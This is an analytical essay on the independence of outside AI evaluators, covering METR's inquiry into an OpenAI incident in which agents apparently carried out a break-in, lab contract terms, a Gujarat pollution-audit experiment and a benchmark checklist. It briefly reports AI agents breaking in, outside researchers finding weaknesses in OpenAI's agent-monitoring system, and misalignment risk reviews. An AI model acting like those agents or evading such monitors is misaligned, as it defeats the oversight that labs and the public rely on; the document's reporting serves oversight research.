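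The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. They worked from about 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators asked how OpenAI had assembled the set, and it invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they noted that the records were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back again in the middle of the month and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search, some of which they already had. The two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts, so the investigators had just over a fifth of the material during their first two visits. METR writes that it significantly expanded and revised its report as a result of the extra visits.

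The evaluators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could only ask for more data and check what they received, for instance by taking 100 of the messages that the agents had sent one another and looking for the transcript behind each. If they had stopped after two days, they could have published an honest report about a sample that OpenAI had chosen. Nothing suggests that OpenAI picked transcripts to make itself look good, and METR praised its willingness to share more.

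OpenAI also helped to set the scope of the inquiry, agreeing on seven questions with METR in advance. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed in public. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That is a sensible question, but a lab might also welcome an answer that blamed the test. The agreement ruled out any judgement on OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes, and the inquiry didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, though a large customer would probably ask about these first.

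METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. That is less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments, so METR could presumably have paid. OpenAI also raised the team's limit on text-processing speed to ten times the original and switched off safety filters that had been getting in the way, which would have been harder to buy. The team used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, do much of the reading. METR warned that its AI assistants were often unreliable and that their work was hard to check.

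OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private report to the company quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft.

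In a footnote, the authors write that METR depends on good working relationships with the labs, and that they worried their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They say these considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

This admission is direct evidence of dependence, because it comes from the people who felt the pressure, and no money was involved. Their worry was for the public, which would know less if one harsh report meant that no lab ever invited investigators again. An evaluator may find that reason harder to resist than an offer of money, because giving way to it can look responsible. Without the private version, readers can't tell which sentences the authors softened, but they can take the admission into account. An evaluator that only wanted to please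 OpenAI would hardly have published it.

METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms for another job at OpenAI that summer. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher to attack the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in late October, about ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and this time the evaluators had no right to reveal the locations of the redactions on their own. They reported finding several new weaknesses and said they hadn't verified OpenAI's claim to have fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards.

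### Negotiations over who edits

By September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators more independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Both companies also planned to host embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's.

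In mid-October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that both labs had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that as late as 5 October they wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. The labs feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the negotiators had discussed having lab employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

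Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

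The account rests on unnamed sources, and people in the middle of a negotiation may want to shame the other side into better terms. But Anthropic's reply confirms part of it, because a right to approve new evaluators' reports is editorial control. Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Such clauses are common in business contracts, but information a lab considers confidential, such as how it trained a model, may also be what a reader needs to judge the risk. If the lab decides what counts as confidential, it can remove the evidence for a finding without disputing it.

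The evaluators had set out their minimum conditions in September, in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation.

In early October, soon after the request for protection, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't determine who is right. Either way, OpenAI engineers will probably remember the dismissals when deciding how frankly to talk to outside evaluators.

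### The terms the labs announced

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
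| Access | Six METR staff get company computers, offices and internal tools on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | Models, code, data and monitoring records, as each agreed assessment requires |
| Kept back | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages; with Apollo, also anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
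| Talking to employees | Much as a colleague would | Mostly people OpenAI has approved; assessors can ask for others |
| Veto on publication | None | None claimed over findings in general, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Confidential information; Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |
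| Delay | No such right announced | OpenAI can request one |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic comparing METR's employee-level access to that of the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison slightly overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and defined the categories of information that it may remove.

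Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR has reached the top tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. SecureBio is therefore writing its review of Anthropic while Anthropic decides whether to promote it, which is when an evaluator has the most reason to be agreeable, though some probation is reasonable for a newcomer who will see trade secrets.

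Anthropic also named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for that work directly. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to large companies, and NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. Anthropic has said that in the long term the funding should come from pooled or government sources.

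OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the field had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

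Mowshowitz lists each evaluator's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has an engagement of about six weeks. METR will study bad behaviour in a single large training run, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of the four evaluators, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

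Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI has no veto but still controls much of what Apollo can publish. OpenAI promised not to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But it can remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from a report built on one engineer's careless remark. But under these terms, the public may get Apollo's verdict without much of the supporting material, and would then have to rely on Apollo's reputation.

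*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommended terms before Anthropic or OpenAI had announced theirs. It called for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, a narrow right for the lab to redact, and a statement from the evaluator on whether each redaction matters to the conclusions. It also recommended that evaluators get any further information they asked for unless the lab gave a specific reason to refuse. Anthropic's deal with METR comes close to these terms on publication. OpenAI's pilots fall short mainly on access, because an assessor with a fixed question and a few months can't follow up on much of what it finds unexpectedly.

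### Criticism from an evaluator with access

Five days after Anthropic announced the deal, METR published a review of one part of the company's August risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their makers didn't intend. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and little because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

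When METR wrote this, it had just received better access than any other evaluator, and Anthropic could presumably take that access back. METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, finding that its February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about models that automate AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published its original and updated reviews together, with an appendix on the differences. So an evaluator can depend on a lab for access and still criticise it in public.

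The October review is weaker evidence about evaluators in general. METR is unusually well funded and well known, and Anthropic would have been severely embarrassed if it had punished METR days after comparing it to a bank examiner. A small evaluator in the lowest tier has no such protection. METR also endorsed Anthropic's overall conclusion, so the review doesn't show what would happen if an evaluator declared a lab's flagship model too dangerous to sell.

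METR had seen examples that Anthropic redacted from the public version of its report, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could correct the overly favourable impression this gave readers only in general terms.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises the main result, that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned readers that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Without that analysis, nobody outside can judge how long the acceleration will last. The main result was still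 published, and many people found it alarming. But this is an imperfect test of Anthropic's tolerance for unfavourable findings, because an investor might read the same result as good news about the company.

### What carries over to benchmark scores

Capability benchmarks are easier to publish and check than safety evaluations, which helps buyers. A lab that launches a strong model usually wants the score published, and the evaluator can publish it without revealing secrets. Outsiders can also buy the finished model and rerun the test. If Anthropic withdrew Artificial Analysis' early access, Artificial Analysis would lose its launch-day article but could still test the next Claude as an ordinary customer. By contrast, METR can't buy the internal transcripts of an incident, and no competing lab can repeat its inquiry to see whether it left anything out.

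So the dispute over vetoes and redactions has little bearing on ordinary benchmark scores. The closest equivalents in benchmarking are Arena's private tests, where the public never sees the losing variants, and the FrontierMath contract, which gave OpenAI a say over what Epoch AI could disclose.

The exclusivity proposed in the October talks would do real damage if it spread to benchmarks. A safety team that works at only one lab at a time can still do a good job, but a benchmark publisher has to test every lab's models to produce a ranking. If a lab made early access conditional on exclusivity, an outside evaluator would become more like a contractor.

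Both kinds of evaluator are short of time. SecureBio agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says independent work often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often have 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. A benchmark team with a few days can run its standard tests but may have to skip repeat runs and the search for broken tasks. Unlike a safety evaluator, it can correct the score later, but by then most buyers will have seen the first one.

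Benchmark publishers probably also feel the pressure to be gentle that METR's footnote describes, since they too want early access to the next model. Nobody at Artificial Analysis or Arena has described feeling it, and METR is unusual in having written it down. Buyers can largely avoid the problem by reading the table of scores and costs before the article that introduces it. A safety report has no such table, so its readers depend on the evaluator's choice of words.

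## Experiments with auditors elsewhere, and the rules proposed for AI

METR admitted that its reliance on labs had influenced how it wrote one report. To learn how much such reliance usually matters, researchers would have to compare evaluators who depend on the company they rate with similar evaluators who don't. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) still lists the effect of conflicts of interest on AI evaluators' judgement as a subject for future research. The simulation in which GPT-4o and Claude each judged a model trained on its own answers was controlled, but it tested language models, which don't risk losing clients.

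Economists have run this kind of experiment on firms that measure factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant picks and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

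*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, before the study, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

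The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
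- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' findings in both groups.

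| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust and soot readings just under the legal limit, by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust and soot readings just under the legal limit, by rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as legal, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of dust and soot readings as above the limit, but 59% were above it when rechecked. The rechecked readings did not cluster just under the limit, as they would have if plants had been aiming for that range.

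Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported readings as legal 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system than at plants that were paying them. So the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining the new system. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, but the share was similar in both groups, and adjusting for the missing audits left the main result much the same.

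Duflo and colleagues also measured emissions at the plants about six months after the last audits, and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For one common measure of organic waste in water, the drop was about 43 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the drop, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator mostly punished extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over it tenfold. The size of the drop also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

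The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused the effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as accuracy pay began, but something else could have changed at the same time. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with higher pay and no rechecks could keep the money without reporting accurately, and one who faced rechecks but still had to win clients would gain from a reputation for leniency.

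The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water, but they call these figures far from definitive. They warn that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. Because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, the experiment didn't test whether plants would pay into one.

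### Credit ratings and honest mistakes

Credit-rating agencies resemble AI evaluators more closely than pollution auditors do, because they sell a judgement about quality that outsiders rely on. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that couldn't get a top rating from one agency went to another.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that measured the effect. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single agency that rated complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their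 judgements predicted later downgrades. Neither study was randomized, so clients who bring a lot of business might differ in other ways. But the studies suggest that evaluators are more lenient with valuable clients, and that keeping graders away from sales staff may help.

An evaluator can also favour a client without meaning to. Max Bazerman and others have argued since the 1990s that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman called this "moral seduction" in a 2006 paper in a journal of management theory. The paper is an argument about how bias arises, so it doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

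The Gujarat result offers some hope, since the same firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. But an auditor who invents a reading knows it is false. Nothing suggests that AI evaluators make up scores. The likelier problem is that they make many defensible choices that happen to favor a good customer, and a bonus for accuracy may do much less to correct a bias they can't see.

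### Where the comparison with benchmarks breaks down

AI evaluators have the same basic conflict of interest as auditors in other fields, since many of them sell testing to the companies they score or want early access to those companies' next models.

But plants in Gujarat needed an audit to stay open, and a cheap false one served that purpose as well as an honest one. No law requires a lab to have a capability score, and a lab wants a score that buyers will believe. Outsiders can also rerun the public tests once a model is on sale, while neighbours of a textile plant couldn't repeat its audit.

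Competition also affects AI evaluators differently. It made Gujarat's auditors worse because plants chose their own auditors and many wanted a lenient one. A lab can't choose whether Artificial Analysis lists its public model, but it can choose which evaluator to quote in its launch announcement. Several competing indexes therefore give a lab several chances to look good, and each evaluator has a small reason to want to be the one quoted.

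Benchmarks are harder to check than chimney soot readings in one respect. Repeating either can show that a result was wrong, but rerunning a benchmark can't show that the evaluator picked the wrong tests or weights. Cheating on benchmarks would also leave less evidence, because leaderboards have no legal limit like the one Gujarat's false readings clustered just below.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, an Illinois law requires large AI developers to undergo yearly outside audits for catastrophic risk from 2028. Labs will then need an audit even if nobody trusts its findings. Auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of the labs, but the law doesn't name a body to decide who qualifies. If labs can choose and pay their auditors and still call them independent, the Illinois system will be close to the one that failed in Gujarat.

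### Disclosure and rules for staff

The cheapest remedies leave the payments unchanged and make evaluators declare or avoid conflicts of interest. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that a group of evaluators released in 2025, takes this approach. Under it, people should not help evaluate a company if they or their close family own shares in it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard's other main conditions as enough access, computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

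AEF-1 doesn't change who pays, and its burden on evaluators is mostly paperwork and lost staff, which could hurt in a small field. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some of the people with the right skills will come from labs and often can't sell their shares for some time.

The share rule removes a personal stake in the result, but it doesn't address evaluators whose biggest customer is a lab or whose investor sits on a lab's board. An evaluator's stated policy can also conflict with its contracts. SecureBio, which follows AEF-1, states that developers have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". But its terms with Anthropic require the company's approval before it publishes, which lets Anthropic hold back a whole report without redacting it.

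*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It would require evaluators to disclose financial ties, standardise contracts so that labs can't shop for a friendly auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between labs and auditors in either direction. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal concerns safety and security, but a benchmark company could adopt the rules on disclosure and staff moves now.

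Under this plan, labs could keep paying their auditors for now, although the authors say other payment models urgently need exploring. They suggest that labs, donors, investors and insurers pay for checks on the quality of audits. The waiting periods would be the greatest burden, since few people can do this work and some would be temporarily barred from it. Several authors work at evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which know the problems well but would gain work if audits became normal.

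Everyone in Gujarat already knew that plants paid their auditors, and the false reports continued, so relying on disclosure is risky. Disclosure gives readers a reason to trust a number less, but it doesn't give them a better one. It probably helps more with benchmarks, because a buyer who distrusts one index can turn to another. Charnock and colleagues, who wrote about evaluators working inside labs, also favour disclosure, as one safeguard among several.

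### Repeat checks

Artificial Analysis' anonymous re-tests are AI benchmarking's closest equivalent to Gujarat's unannounced visits. Consumer Reports, an American magazine and testing group, does something similar with cars. According to Hand's *Test AI, Against What?*, its shoppers negotiate like anyone else and pay the retail price, and the dealer usually learns only afterwards who was buying.

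The evaluator pays for these checks, but re-testing a random fifth of models would add only about a fifth to its costs. Regular cheating would still be hard to hide. If a lab supplied a special version of its model for ten evaluations, each with a 20% chance of a recheck, it would have about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of never being rechecked.

Artificial Analysis checks the labs, but nobody checks Artificial Analysis as the colleges checked the auditors. An outside organisation that re-ran the evaluations behind a random fifth of its published scores might have caught mistakes such as the wrong answer keys sooner. That organisation would need the private questions, which would add a risk of leaks, and somebody would have to pay it. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of a common fund for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies that paid into the fund nor the original evaluator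 could block the work.

Governments can also run tests themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme to evaluate models on test data that stays hidden, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Taxpayers would presumably pay for it. A public agency doesn't need to win labs as customers, though it can come under political pressure.

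### Assigned evaluators and pooled money

Two of the proposals would stop labs choosing and paying their own evaluators, as the Gujarat experiment did with plants.

Koivula and Tlaie want labs to put about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund, which they estimated in 2025 would come to $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would have to stop working with a lab after a set period. Gujarat already had a similar time limit for auditors, and it didn't prevent false reports.

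The sums are large for benchmarking. Ten million dollars would pay for about a thousand full runs of the Artificial Analysis index with Claude Fable 5, though most of an evaluator's budget goes on other things, such as staff and new tests. The weakness is that labs would join by choice. Kalkar and colleagues make the same point about the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into a trust to protect the board's independence, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to it.

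Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make payment compulsory. They base their proposal on the US board that oversees companies' financial auditors and is funded by fees companies must pay by law. One body would decide which evaluators qualify. A separately governed administrator would collect the fees, choose an evaluator for each job and pay the evaluator as it completed agreed stages of the work. A lab could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or the wrong skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

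This would fix auditor shopping, and an evaluator would no longer fear losing a client over a bad result. Unlike in Gujarat, where auditors were drawn at random, the administrator would choose among competing bids or rotate the work, so evaluators would have a reason to please the administrator instead. The plan also lacks Gujarat's accuracy bonus. Reviews of an evaluator's past work would affect its chances of getting more. This incentive is weaker and slower, but it may suit a field where nobody can say exactly what the right answer was.

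The plan needs legislation and several organisations that don't exist yet. All four of its authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they may be inclined to think the effort worthwhile. The process would also be slow for launch-day benchmarks. The authors put the average gap between a leading lab's releases at about two months, and a round of bidding could use up much of that time. Assigned evaluators make more sense for safety audits and for tests of a finished product, such as an AI tutor in schools, than for choosing between this month's coding models.

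### Who controls the computers

Even an evaluator with neutral funding may need a lab's permission to run its tests. Adan and colleagues looked at this problem in 12 African evaluation projects and in joint tests by a network of government AI institutes. In one 2025 joint test, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and the records don't show Kenya running any models.

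In the cases the researchers studied, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing, data, funding or model access behind it were at most partly independent. The sample is small, and the judgments rest on documents, but the researchers' way of classifying support is still useful to buyers. They count a donor's grant as money the evaluator controls, but a provider's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, evaluators have only partial control over the free credits and early access they get from labs.

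To be independent, evaluators need access to models along with control over what they test, how they test it, what they publish and whether they can continue. Donors or governments would have to pay for the computing that labs now provide free. Early access is harder to secure because a lab can refuse to sell it, so only a contract or a law could protect it. A benchmark company can at least reduce the problem by testing the public model at its own expense and treating the launch-day score as provisional.

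### A checklist for application developers

None of these schemes will help a company that has to choose a model this month, but the company can check most of what matters about a score using public pages. The list below runs roughly from the quickest check to the slowest.

- Who ran the test? A lab's own run of an outsider's benchmark is still a self-reported score.
- Who wrote the questions, and who has seen the answers? If a lab paid for or owns them, look for a separate score on questions that it hasn't seen.
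- What does the evaluator get from labs? Look for customers, investors, free credits and early access. A missing disclosure means that the answer is unknown.
- Is the tested model the one on sale? Match the version, the effort setting and the harness, and find the cost at those settings.
- How many attempts or versions came before the published score, and were other tests left out? *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning evaluations, has evaluators register their plan in advance and explain any changes, which makes selective reporting easier to spot. Few launch posts offer anything similar.
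- Has anyone else repeated the result on the public model? If not, wait a week or two where possible.
- Is the lead bigger than chance? A lead of a few points on one test usually isn't, so see whether an index with different tests and different customers gives the same order.
- Does the winner still win on cost per solved task once failures have a price and the success rates shift by a few points?
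- Does the result hold on the company's own work? Put the two or three remaining models through a blind private test.
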